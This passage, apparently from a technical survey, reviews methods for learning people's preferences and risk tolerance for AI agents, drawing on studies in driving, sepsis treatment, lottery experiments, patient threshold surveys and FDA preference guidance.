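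Some comparisons between policies have predictable answers, so asking about them reveals little. Suppose policy A saves 90% of patients with an average stay of six days, B saves 88% with eight days, and C saves 85% with four days. Anyone who cares about survival and short stays will choose A over B, because A is better on both. A choice between A and C shows whether the person would accept five more deaths per hundred patients for stays that are two days shorter. Milani and colleagues therefore remove every policy that another policy dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. The remaining policies form the Pareto frontier. From these, the algorithm picks the pair whose two possible answers would lead to the most different estimates.

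The benefit was small when Milani and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They scored the final policy from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the user's preferences. In a simple driving game, the full method scored 0.977, compared with 0.967 without the filter and 0.971 with questions chosen at random. The score fell to 0.716 when the algorithm asked all its questions before it began to generate better policies, because it used them to compare poor ones. The filter also relies on a complete list of features. If policy B spared patients a ventilator and nobody had listed ventilation, the filter would discard a policy that some patients want.

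Demonstrations can give a preference-learning algorithm prior information about driving before it collects feedback from a new user. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) builds a virtual driver from laps that skilled drivers recorded on a test track. The virtual driver then answers the 243 clearest of more than 4.8 million possible comparisons, and its answers provide the prior information.

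### Checking the fitted reward

Most developers fit the reward to the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula. One way to check the fitted reward is to count how often it orders a pair as the person did. Ignoring ties, Muslimani and colleagues' trajectory alignment coefficient is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A reward that agrees with the expert on 126 of 148 pairs scores 0.70. The six lunar lander practitioners who saw this score as they worked produced better rewards, with a success rate of 63%, but still made 44 adjustments on average.

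The researchers then trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. This limits the penalty for a confident prediction that contradicts the person's answer to at most 2. The usual penalty has no upper limit, so a few careless answers may distort the reward.

The check needs many comparisons. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which concerns a racing game, used 400 comparisons to test whether the coefficient could predict preferences between trained agents. The coefficient became reliable only above a certain number of comparisons, and the main experiments had collected at most 40.

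### Asking about treatments that nobody has tried

A hospital cannot try out a new policy on patients to produce clips for doctors to judge. Its records show only what clinicians did, and the most useful question to ask them may be about a course of treatment no patient has had.

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed asking about simulated patients. Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, works as follows:

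1. Train five models on the records to predict how a patient's condition changes after each treatment. Where the five disagree, the records contain too little evidence.
2. Train five reward models on the answers so far. Find the best policy under each, with a penalty for treatments whose effects are uncertain.
3. Simulate patients under these policies, and pick the two trajectories on which the reward models disagree most about what the expert would choose.
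4. Ask the expert, add the answer to the data and return to step 2.

When the questions run out, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total of

$$\bar{r} - c_1 d_1 - c_2 d_2$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward that the five reward models predict for one treatment step. The term $d_1$ measures disagreement among the reward models, $d_2$ measures disagreement among the patient models, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how heavily to penalise each. The algorithm therefore seeks information about what the expert wants but tends to avoid treatments with unknown effects. It also queries the expert only about policies that could still be the best, since much of the uncertainty about a reward does not affect which policy is best.

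The researchers tested Sim-OPRL on a sepsis simulator with three treatments that can each be on or off, and 1,440 possible patient states, which combine vital signs, blood glucose and whether the patient has diabetes. The algorithm had 10,000 recorded episodes of up to 20 steps, generated by a near-optimal policy that sometimes acted at random. To come within 20 points of the best possible policy on a 100-point scale, Sim-OPRL needed 225 comparisons on average. Picking the most uncertain pairs from the records took 642. An algorithm that could experiment on the simulated patients needed 75, so being unable to experiment tripled the number of comparisons.

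Pace and colleagues generated the answers to all 225 comparisons from the simulator's own reward, which is +1 for survival and −1 for death, instead of asking clinicians. The algorithm therefore learned roughly what could have been written in one line of code. Clinicians care about more than survival and sometimes contradict each other, so they would probably have to answer more comparisons.

Good records can save questions. According to the researchers' analysis, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to

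$$\frac{1}{(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_T)^2}$$

where ε is the loss in performance that the developer will tolerate and $\varepsilon_T$ is the loss that comes from errors in the patient models. If the developer tolerates 20 points and the models' errors cost 10, the denominator is 100. If the errors cost 15, it is 25, and the expert has to answer four times as many questions. If they cost 20, the guarantee fails however many questions the expert answers.

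### A sepsis reward from discharge summaries

Even 225 comparisons of hospital stays would take clinicians a long time. Tan and colleagues, whose study appeared in April 2026, avoid asking anyone. Their records come from a hospital in Boston, where each admission ends with a discharge summary describing the patient's illness, treatment and condition on leaving. The language model that graded the summaries, GPT-OSS-120B, had instructions to act as an expert in intensive care and use this scale:

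| Grade | Course of the illness |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sudden or early death, perhaps with something that doctors could have changed |
| 2 | Death after a long, expected or inevitable decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting damage, or discharge to a hospice |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The model also gave each summary a relevance score from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed about sepsis treatment. A program then paired patients with different grades. For a pair with grades $y_i > y_j$, relevance scores $\eta_i$ and $\eta_j$, and predicted returns $R_i$ and $R_j$, the penalty is

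$$(y_i - y_j)\,\eta_i\,\eta_j \,\log\!\left(1 + e^{\,m_{ij} - (R_i - R_j)}\right)$$

This is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty with weighting factors in front and a margin $m_{ij}$ added. The factors give a pair more weight when its grades are further apart and its summaries are more relevant. If both summaries have a relevance of 0.9, a pair graded 5 and 2 has a weight of 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, while a pair graded 5 and 4 has a weight of 0.81. The margin also grows with the gap in grades, and it pushes the reward model to score the better course well above the other.

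The language model graded the summaries much as clinicians did. On the 150 summaries that three clinicians also graded, the model gave the same grade as a clinician 72% of the time, while two clinicians matched 74% of the time. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.91 between the model and clinicians and 0.92 between clinicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on relevance was lower, at 0.66 and 0.68. The clinicians used the same five grades and read the same summaries, so these figures show that the model can apply the scale. The comparison did not test whether the scale puts the outcomes in the right order.

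Tan and colleagues used the 25,370 intensive-care stays to train one policy on this reward and others on standard rewards. Nobody has treated a patient with any of these policies. To evaluate them, the researchers measured how far each patient's treatment was from each policy's recommendations. They then related that distance to the patient's outcome, adjusting for age, initial severity and other illnesses. If a policy is good, patients whose treatment was further from it should do worse. The table shows the change in outcome for each standard deviation of extra distance.

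| Reward used in training | Days free of organ support, first week | Hours until shock ends | Odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | −0.84 | +7.8 | × 1.62 |
| Organ failure score and lactate | −0.64 | +5.4 | × 1.65 |
| Survival only | −0.62 | +5.1 | × 1.65 |
| Early-warning score | −0.49 | +6.5 | × 1.36 |
| None (random policy) | +0.21 | −4.2 | × 0.99 |

On this measure, the discharge-summary policy does best on recovery and about as well as the survival policy on deaths. The pattern was the same in a second set of 4,404 patients, from Amsterdam, though the differences in recovery were mostly smaller.

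These results are not evidence that following the policy would help anyone. Doctors give more drugs to patients who are getting worse, and adjusting for how ill patients were at the start cannot fully remove the resulting bias. The recovery measures also depend partly on the treatment itself. A day counts as free of organ support only if the patient received no vasopressors, and shock counts as over only once vasopressors have stopped. A policy that recommends low doses will therefore look good, because the patients whose treatment came closest to it received low doses.

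The random policy's results suggest that this problem is real. Although the policy uses no medical knowledge, patients whose doses were further from its recommendations came out of shock about four hours sooner. This is probably because random doses average out to the middle of the range, far from the doses given to the many patients who needed little or no medication. Tan and colleagues describe the random policy's results as weak or inconsistent and say that their analysis establishes associations, not causes. The Amsterdam data cannot resolve the question either, because doctors there also give more drugs to sicker patients.

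### Does a discharge summary record a preference?

Tan and colleagues argue that discharge summaries contain implicit preferences, since doctors describe in them how well treatment worked and how fully the patient recovered. But a preference is between alternatives, and each summary describes only one patient and one course of treatment. The language model is also instructed to grade each case without reference to other patients, so comparisons appear only when the program pairs the grades.

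The researchers chose the order of the grades. A summary may report that a patient died suddenly on the second day, but not that this is one grade worse than a slow, expected death, or that a slow death is one grade worse than surviving on a permanent ventilator, which some patients would refuse. If the researchers swapped grades 2 and 3, every comparison between patients with those grades would reverse, even though the summaries would stay the same.

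Each pair also compares two different patients, whereas the two clips of the off-road robot began in the same place. A 5 might belong to a healthy 40-year-old and a 2 to a frail 85-year-old, whose grades would differ however well the doctors treated them. The reward model takes the patient's condition into account, so it can partly separate illness from treatment. But the doctor wrote the summary after the outcome was known, so the model can't separate good decisions from good luck, and a reckless treatment that happened to work gets a 5.

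The preferences come from the grading scale rather than the summaries, which supply the facts. This isn't necessarily a weakness, because a hospital could show patients the five grades and ask them to change the order, which is much easier than inspecting thousands of comparisons.

To train their driving system, Liu and colleagues needed comparisons of how aggressive two manoeuvres were, but they found human labelling too expensive and wrote a rule instead. The rule gives points for speed and throttle. When another vehicle is within 20 metres, it also gives points for closeness to that vehicle and for straying from the lane. After training, the driver can express a preference by setting the car's aggressiveness with a slider, but the comparisons behind the slider reflect only the researchers' definition of aggressiveness.

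### Human judgements of driving

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving company Waymo, used human judgements in *VL-DPO* (2026). Their model sees four seconds of traffic and predicts the car's path for the next five. Human raters had scored three possible paths from 0 to 10 in each of 2,037 training scenes and 479 test scenes, which gives three pairwise comparisons per scene.

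The researchers trained on these comparisons with direct preference optimization, a method that skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy itself. If path $w$ beat path $l$, the penalty is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to a path, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this training, σ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry formula, and β controls how far the policy may move. At the start, the two policies are identical and the penalty is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the winner and halving that of the loser reduces the penalty to 0.22.

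Before this training, the model's paths earned an average of 7.29 on the raters' scale. Training it to imitate the top-rated path in each scene raised the score to 7.84, and adding the human comparisons raised it to 8.01. The human comparisons also reduced the car's average distance from the top-rated path from 2.88 metres to 2.67. When Xu and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with ones from an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score reached 8.16. They suggest that Gemini's comparisons were more varied and informative, but the gain may come from quantity alone, because Gemini chose the best of 12 paths, which gives 11 comparisons per scene. Without imitation of the top-rated paths, Gemini's comparisons raised the score to only 7.44, so most of the improvement still depended on the raters.

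Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out to make a car drive more aggressively. Searching for suitable scenes by hand was inefficient, so they used moments when drivers had taken over from the automated system, sometimes because it was too conservative. They collected 4,489 clips of aggressive driving and rewarded the model for staying close to the human driver's path. They gathered comparisons only at the end, when five professional annotators judged pairs of paths in 199 scenes without knowing which model had produced them. The retrained model matched the aggressive style at least as well as the original in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for a version trained by ordinary imitation. Both figures are flattering, because ties count as successes and the researchers picked scenes in which the original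 model's style was clearly wrong.

The annotators judged whether a path fitted the style they had been given. An annotator could correctly pick the path that swings around a cyclist into the oncoming lane without wanting to ride in that car, so the choice would not reveal what chance of a collision the annotator would accept.

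## Measuring risk tolerance by asking people

To find out how large a chance of harm people would accept, an interviewer has to state the probabilities in the question. Economists have long asked such questions about small sums of money, and health researchers ask them about side effects.

### Price lists

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people a list of ten choices between two lotteries. Option A pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. In each choice, both options have the same chance of paying their higher amount, and this chance rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. After a person makes all ten choices, the experimenter picks one at random and plays the chosen lottery for cash.

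Option A is safer because its two amounts are close together. It also has the higher average payoff in the first four rows, but B has the higher average from row 5 on. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average, therefore picks A four times and then switches to B. More cautious people switch later. Everyone should have switched by row 10, where the choice is between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85.

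To turn the switching row into a number, Holt and Laury assume a utility function of the form

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

where $r$ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. It is zero for a risk-neutral person, 0.5 for someone with a square-root utility function and negative for someone who likes risk. Suppose a person picks A up to row 6 and B from row 7 onwards. Preferring A in row 6 means that

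$$0.6\,u(2.00) + 0.4\,u(1.60) > 0.6\,u(3.85) + 0.4\,u(0.10)$$

which is true only if $r$ is above about 0.41. Preferring B in row 7 requires $r$ to be below about 0.68, so this person's coefficient lies somewhere between the two.

| Row | Chance of the higher amount | Average of A minus average of B | $r$ if this is the last A | People, amounts as listed | People, 20 times the amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
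| 1 | 10% | $1.17 | below −0.95 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 20% | $0.83 | −0.95 to −0.49 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 30% | $0.50 | −0.49 to −0.15 | 6% | 4% |
| 4 | 40% | $0.16 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 13% |
| 5 | 50% | −$0.18 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 19% |
| 6 | 60% | −$0.51 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 23% |
| 7 | 70% | −$0.85 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 22% |
| 8 | 80% | −$1.18 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 11% |
| 9 | 90% | −$1.52 | above 1.37 | 1% | 6% |
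| 10 | 100% | −$1.85 | (a mistake) | | |

The last two columns show how many people fell into each range when Holt and Laury paid real money. (The figures for rows 1 and 9 include anyone who picked A zero or ten times.) Even with less than four dollars at stake, about two-thirds of people were more cautious than a risk-neutral person. In the first round, 28 of the 212 participants switched back from B to A at least once, which no value of $r$ can explain. Holt and Laury simply counted how often each person picked A.

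The ranges are wide enough to group together people who would make different decisions. People with a square-root utility function and people with a cube-root one ($r$ = 0.67) both pick A six times, so their answers don't distinguish them. But if they felt the same way about risking years of life as about risking money, only the square-root group would take the earlier gamble on ten good years over a certain eight.

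### Random pairs and ordered menus

A price list is a lot to take in, and people may be drawn towards the middle or the end of it. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two simpler formats. In one, the person sees a single pair of lotteries picked at random, chooses one and moves on to the next pair. This is easy to explain, but no answer puts the person in a definite range. A researcher has to estimate $r$ from all the answers together, much as a developer fits a reward model. Holt and Laury used a formula that would serve for this:

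$$P(A) = \frac{U_A^{1/\mu}}{U_A^{1/\mu} + U_B^{1/\mu}}$$

$U_A$ and $U_B$ are the expected utilities of the two lotteries, and μ measures how erratic the person's choices are. If μ is 0.1, someone with a square-root utility function has a 59% chance of picking A in row 6 of the price list and a 33% chance in row 7.

Without the noise parameter μ, careless choices would look like a risk attitude. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* that most tasks misclassify people who choose at random as risk seekers. On Holt and Laury's list, however, a person who tosses a coin for every row picks A five times on average, which counts as slight risk aversion.

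The other format is an ordered menu, from which the person picks one favourite. Clatterbuck and colleagues take an example from a German survey by Dohmen and colleagues. People imagine that they have won 100,000 euros and can invest any part of it, in steps of 20,000, in an asset that is equally likely to double or halve in two years. One answer places each person on a scale, but the scale is coarse at the less risk-averse end. The asset gains 25% on average, so a risk-neutral person would invest everything, but so would someone with a square-root utility function. Someone with a cube-root utility function would invest 80,000. The menu therefore separates the square-root investor from the cube-root investor, which the price list could not do, but it does not separate the risk-neutral investor from the square-root investor, as the list did.

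Financial firms use similar menus with real products. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce one that offers a conservative, a moderate and an aggressive portfolio. These returned 8.1%, 9.4% and 10.0% a year between 1970 and 2014, with maximum losses of 14%, 32% and 44%. For an agent that manages savings, the advantage of such a menu is that clients see how large a loss they are agreeing to, although they don't see how likely it is.

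### The standard gamble

In a standard gamble, the interviewer asks a patient to imagine living with some condition, such as lasting kidney damage, and to consider a treatment that restores full health with probability $p$ and otherwise causes death. The interviewer varies $p$ until the patient finds the treatment and the condition equally good. Under expected utility theory, the condition then has a utility of $p$ on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

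In the earlier example of a treatment agent, two patients both rated kidney damage at 80 out of 100. The patient who goes by the average would be indifferent at $p$ = 0.80, and the one who accepts at most a 5% chance of death would be indifferent at $p$ = 0.95. If the agent uses these numbers as utilities, it will correctly give the first patient the higher dose, which has an 85% chance of full recovery, and keep the second on the standard dose.

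The number combines how bad the condition is with how much the patient fears the gamble. That combination suits an agent choosing between gambles with death as the bad outcome, but it could mislead a hospital deciding how much to spend on preventing kidney damage. The cautious patient's 0.95 makes the damage look trivial, even though both patients mind it equally. According to *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, the method also takes patients a lot of time and thought and can give biased estimates.

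### Raising the risk until someone refuses

In the threshold technique, the interviewer starts with a treatment that a doctor might offer, keeps its benefit fixed, and raises the chance of one harm until the person refuses. The highest chance the person still accepts is their maximum acceptable risk. *Different diseases, different needs* applies the method to gene therapy for rare inherited disorders, using harms drawn from focus groups that discussed the choice.

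Simons, Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, put such questions to 289 parents, siblings and children of people with rheumatoid arthritis, a painful long-term disease of the joints. Participants imagined that they had joint pain and a 60% chance of developing the disease within two years. A year of treatment would reduce the chance to 20%, but it carried some risk of mild side effects, of serious infection and of a serious, possibly irreversible side effect. The questions about the last of these might go as follows:

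1. The chance of the serious side effect is 0.02%, or 2 in 10,000. The participant takes the treatment, so the next question raises the risk.
2. The chance is 0.05%. The participant still takes the treatment.
3. The chance is 0.1%. The participant refuses, and the questions about this harm stop.

The participant's maximum acceptable risk is between 0.05% and 0.1%. If 10,000 people like the participant took the treatment, it would prevent 4,000 cases of arthritis, and the participant would accept at most 5 to 10 serious side effects in return. An agent acting for this person should use 0.05% as its limit, because that is the highest risk the person accepted.

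If the participant had refused at 0.02%, the survey would have tried 0.01% and then 0.001%. While it varied one harm, it held the other two at their starting levels, which are in bold here:

| Harm | Levels shown | Average maximum acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mild side effects | 2, 4, **5**, 7, 10% | 29.08% |
| Serious infection | 1, 1.5, **2**, 3, 5% | 9.09% |
| Serious side effect | 0.001, 0.01, **0.02**, 0.05, 0.1% | 0.85% |

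All three averages are above the highest risk level that participants saw. When a participant accepts that level, we know only that their maximum is somewhere above it, and a statistical model has to estimate how far. The average for the serious side effect, 0.85%, is more than eight times the highest level in the survey, 0.1%. When Simons and colleagues adjusted for participants' age, education and beliefs, the estimate fell to −0.28%, with a standard error of 0.80, and a negative risk is impossible. The safe conclusion is that many participants would accept at least 0.1%. A developer who set an agent's risk tolerance to 0.85% would be relying mostly on the statistical model's assumptions.

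The technique also tests one harm at a time, while a patient has to accept all the risks of a treatment together. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, warn that testing risks separately can mislead decision makers, and work out which combinations of risks people would accept. Each maximum acceptable risk is the level at which that risk alone cancels out the benefit. If an agent treated the three maximums as separate limits, it could recommend a treatment that reached all of them, and the person would refuse it.

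### Discrete-choice experiments

In a discrete-choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between treatments that differ in several ways. One treatment might cut the chance of arthritis by 40 percentage points but carry a 5% risk of infection, while the other cuts it by 20 points with a 1% risk. The researcher then fits a weight for each feature, usually with a formula related to Bradley-Terry.

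In an invented example, each percentage point cut from the chance of arthritis adds 0.05 to a treatment's score, and each percentage point of infection risk subtracts 0.25. A 40-point reduction in the chance of arthritis adds 2.0, so the maximum acceptable risk of infection is 2.0/0.25, or 8%. At that risk, the treatment scores the same as no treatment, so the formula predicts that half the choices will go each way. At 6%, it predicts that 62% will favour the treatment. A group's "maximum acceptable risk" may therefore be one that nearly half its members would turn down.

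Simons and colleagues say that discrete-choice experiments need large samples, whereas 100 people or fewer are enough for most threshold studies. The threshold technique also gives a range for each person, which an agent serving one patient needs. Researchers nevertheless use it much less. *Risky Business*, a review that Cheng, Cornelius and colleagues presented in May 2026 at the conference of ISPOR, a health economics society, covered 60 studies that measured risk tolerance. Of these, 43 used discrete-choice experiments and 11 used threshold methods.

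The review also found that 36 studies allowed preferences to vary continuously between people, but 21 reported one risk tolerance for everybody. Cheng and colleagues think reporting a single tolerance may throw away important information. If half of patients accept up to a 2% chance of infection and the other half accept up to 10%, an agent with a limit of 6% will expose the first half to risks they reject and withhold treatments the second half want.

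### How a regulator uses the answers

The US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medical devices may be sold, has been collecting data on patients' risk tolerance for over a decade. In 2015 it and a research institute ran the first national study of how much risk patients would accept from weight-loss devices.

In a later case, the manufacturer NxStage wanted to market its home dialysis machine for patients to use with no caregiver present. The machine cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. NxStage ran a threshold study of 142 patients, according to Hogan Lovells' *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance* (2026). The patients were already using dialysis at home, and the survey was meant to find the highest risks of death and of a dislodged needle that they would accept, according to Innolitics' *NxStage System One*, a copy of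 the device's record. The FDA cleared the new use in August 2017. MDIC, a medical device consortium whose guidance NxStage had followed, calls it the first clearance of its type in which numerical data on patients' preferences played a role.

In March 2026 the FDA issued new advice on such studies, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026). The advice is not binding, and companies need not submit preference data. A month earlier, the agency had issued a draft international guideline for medicines, *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies* (2026). A warning in the March guidance applies directly to the arthritis averages. Hogan Lovells quotes the guidance as saying that extrapolation beyond the levels in a study is "generally not considered a valid practice".

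FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* describes the dialysis study as showing that some patients would accept the risks of treating themselves alone. This is enough for a regulator, because clearing a device gives patients an option that each of them can refuse. But an agent that chooses a patient's treatment has to know whether that patient would accept the risks.

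### Real and imagined stakes

Nobody in the arthritis survey faced an infection, and people may not know how they would choose if they did. Holt and Laury tested this with money. They multiplied all the amounts in their list by 20, 50 and 90, and either paid the winnings or asked people to imagine them.

When the money was real, people became much more cautious as the amounts grew. They picked the safe option 5.2 times on average with the original amounts, 6.0 times at 20 times the stakes, 6.8 times at 50 and 7.2 times at 90. When the money was imaginary, the average stayed between 4.9 and 5.3. Of the 93 people who answered with both real and imaginary money at 20 times the stakes, 44 were more cautious with real money and 7 were less cautious. At 90 times the stakes, 6 of 18 people picked the safe option in all of the first nine rows. In row 9, this meant giving up $136 on average to avoid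 a 10% chance of leaving with $9.

These people had all filled in the low-stakes list first, so practice might have affected their later answers. In a 2005 follow-up, also called *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury had most of their 216 students fill in only one list. With real money, the average rose from 5.7 safe choices at the original stakes to 6.7 at 20 times those stakes. With imaginary money, the averages were 5.6 and 5.7. People therefore predicted their choices well at low stakes but underestimated their caution at high stakes.

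People's choices about hypothetical losses are also unreliable. Laury found that when payments were hypothetical, more than half of the people who avoided risk with gains took risks with losses, as prospect theory predicts. When the payments were real, the most common pattern was to avoid risk with both.

If people also overestimate their tolerance for health risks, the maximum acceptable risks from health surveys are too high. Holt and Laury's experiments involved only money, so they provide no direct evidence of this, and running the equivalent with infections would be unethical. But the possibility is a reason to set an agent's limit below the stated maximum and to ask again when a patient faces the actual decision.

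### Whether the answers are stable and agree

A useful measure of risk attitude should give a person about the same score when they retake it a month later, and different measures should rank people in about the same order. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a correlation of 0.8 between repeated tests as evidence of reliability, and a correlation of at least 0.5 between different measures as acceptable agreement.

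Most measures of risk tolerance fall well short of perfect reliability. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (2025) combines data on 358 measures of three kinds: self-ratings of willingness to take risks, counts of risky habits such as smoking, and behavioural tasks such as choices between lotteries. The estimated reliability, meaning the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, is 0.61 for self-ratings, 0.60 for habits and 0.25 for behavioural tasks.

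A reliability of 0.25 means that three-quarters of an unusual score's distance from the average is probably noise. If this figure applied to the price list, where the average is 5.2 safe choices, the best estimate for someone who made 9 would be about 6, which suggests fairly ordinary caution rather than extreme caution. Longer tests are more reliable than single questions, so a developer who relies on lotteries should ask for many choices. People's scores on all the measures also change over the years, so an agent that serves someone for a decade can't rely on one interview.

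Different measures of risk tolerance agree only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.17. Two self-ratings correlate at 0.41 on average and two behavioural tasks at 0.20, while measures of different types correlate at about 0.1 or lower. The reliability of the measures accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed, so noise does not seem to explain the weak agreement. The measures may capture different things. The wording of a question can also change how people's attitude to risk appears. Holt and Laury note that people ask a high price to sell a lottery ticket, as if they liked risk, but offer a low price to buy the same ticket, as if they disliked it.

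### A single question from 0 to 10

The simplest method is to ask people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (completely willing). Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans to do this. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that the answers were a fairly reliable measure of people's general attitude to risk. That attitude was related to smoking, traffic offences and choice of occupation, and these in turn helped predict choices in experiments with real money.

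The survey also asked about risk in separate areas of life, including driving, health, careers and finances. One underlying factor explained about 60% of the variation in the answers, which Dohmen and colleagues take as consistent with a single trait. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because answers about different areas had correlations of about 0.5, and any five or six questions that all correlate at that level will produce a factor that explains about 60% of the variation. At that correlation, a person's answer about driving accounts for only a quarter of the variation in answers about money, so someone who takes risks when driving may still be cautious with their pension.

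Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on hypothetical lotteries to learn a user's risk attitude. People find them difficult, choose differently when the stakes are real and get different scores on different tests. They put more trust in records of what users actually do and in broad self-reports. (Questions about particular episodes, such as when someone reached the airport three years ago, suffer from poor memory and from people's wish to look good.)

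They propose sorting users into five classes by their answer to the 0-to-10 question and giving each class an agent with a matching profile. For users who answer 2 or 3, a travel-planning agent aims to reach the airport four hours before an international flight. It allows three hours for those who answer 4 to 6 and one hour for those who answer 9 or 10. The agent then adjusts to the user's behaviour, but does not use what it learns about investments in decisions about health.

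The evidence on reliability gives some support to self-ratings, which are more consistent than lottery choices. Paying people doesn't remove the difference, because most of the behavioural tasks in the 2025 meta-analysis already involve real incentives. However, consistent answers can still be wrong. People have nothing at stake when they answer the 0-to-10 question, and self-ratings may agree with each other partly because they use similar words and scales.

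A larger gap in the proposal is that an answer of 3 doesn't specify a probability. The developer, or an expert the developer consults, has to decide that 3 means four hours at the airport. This does little harm for flights, where most people can picture the consequences of two hours more or less. In medicine, someone would have to decide whether 3 means a 1% or a 5% chance of serious infection, with nothing in the patient's answer to base that on. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that the most cautious profile might mean planning for the worst 5% of outcomes. But changing CVaR's α can reverse the choice of treatment, so whoever assigns values of α to the classes would have more influence over the treatment than the patient who chose between 3 and 4.

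The threshold technique is better for particular harms because its answers are in the right units, although the stakes are still imagined. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise anyone who does use hypothetical questions to ask about the area in which the agent will work, keep the categories broad and stay close to real decisions, and the technique fits this advice.

Combining the two methods would work only if patients' answers to the 0-to-10 question predicted their specific limits. A developer could then ask every patient that question, ask only a sample of them the threshold questions, and give each class the typical limit of its members in the sample. If the correlation is only about 0.1, as it is between self-ratings and lottery choices, the general answer would account for 1% of the variation in limits, and giving everyone the same limit would work nearly as well.

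## Inferring risk tolerance from what people do

Questionnaires about risk rely on people to predict their own behaviour. A developer who can watch people drive, invest or attend a clinic could instead infer their preferences from their decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for goals that would make the observed behaviour sensible. Most versions assume that people care only about the average result, so any caution has to be explained by their goals. If a driver leaves a long gap to the car in front, the inferred goals will include a strong dislike of collisions. Singh and colleagues also let the attitude to risk differ from person to person, and infer it from the same behaviour.

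### How an action rules out risk attitudes

Singh and colleagues assume that a person minimises a coherent risk measure of cost. Such a measure takes the largest average cost across a set of probability distributions, called the risk envelope, so finding someone's risk attitude means finding that set. The envelope contains only the true distribution for a risk-neutral person, and every possible distribution for someone who always plans for the worst case.

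In a simplified example, the car in front either brakes or keeps going, and the driver behind chooses a gap of $u$ car lengths. The driver wants to stay close, so the gap costs $u^2$ if the car in front keeps going. A short gap is dangerous if it brakes, and the cost is then $(10-u)^2$. The true chance of braking is 30%. A developer who knows these costs can proceed as follows:

1. Start with every probability of braking from 0 to 1.
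2. Observe the driver, who keeps a gap of four car lengths.
3. Find the probability that would make this gap the best one. If the chance of braking is $q$, the average cost is $q(10-u)^2 + (1-q)u^2$, which is lowest at $u = 10q$. A gap of four is therefore best at $q = 0.4$.
4. Rule out all higher probabilities, because a driver whose envelope reached 0.5 would have kept a gap of five.
5. Repeat with the next action.

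A risk-neutral driver who knew the true odds would keep a gap of three, so this driver acts as if braking were more likely than it is. The observation does not reveal the lowest probability of braking in the envelope, because at gaps below five braking is the worse outcome and only the highest probability affects the choice.

With three possible manoeuvres, the distributions form a triangle, and each action cuts off a piece along a straight line. Linear programming, which optimises under linear limits, finds that line. If the person always chooses their best action, the remaining region always contains the true envelope, so the estimate errs towards caution. Singh and colleagues prove that the method predicts the person's actions exactly, given unlimited examples from a full range of situations and suitably curved costs. In a simulated test, about ten examples were enough for accurate predictions.

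However, the method does not account for human error. If the driver drifted to a gap of two through inattention, the algorithm would rule out every probability above 0.2, and no later observation could restore them.

Real driving also involves several decisions in a row, and the developer doesn't know the costs. The exact method would then need to know what the driver would have done if the other car had behaved differently. For this case, Singh and colleagues use maximum likelihood. They give the envelope a fixed number of flat sides and assume that the person chooses action $a$ with probability

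$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\tau(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta\,\tau(a')}}$$

Here $\tau(a)$ is the risk-adjusted cost of the action, and β measures how reliably the person picks the action with the lowest cost. With two actions and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with costs in place of scores. The algorithm adjusts the sides of the envelope and the weights of the different costs to make the person's actual actions as probable as possible. This version tolerates mistakes, but it no longer guarantees that the estimate contains the true envelope.

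### Ten drivers in a simulator

Singh and colleagues tested the second version on ten people, who used a steering wheel and pedals to follow a car in a driving simulator. The instructions said that the lead car's driver was erratic and told participants to follow as closely as possible without hitting the car. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car randomly carried on, sped up or slowed down, with a 30% chance of each, or changed lanes, with a 10% chance. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the odds. After about a minute of practice, they drove for a minute to provide training data and for another minute to test the predictions.

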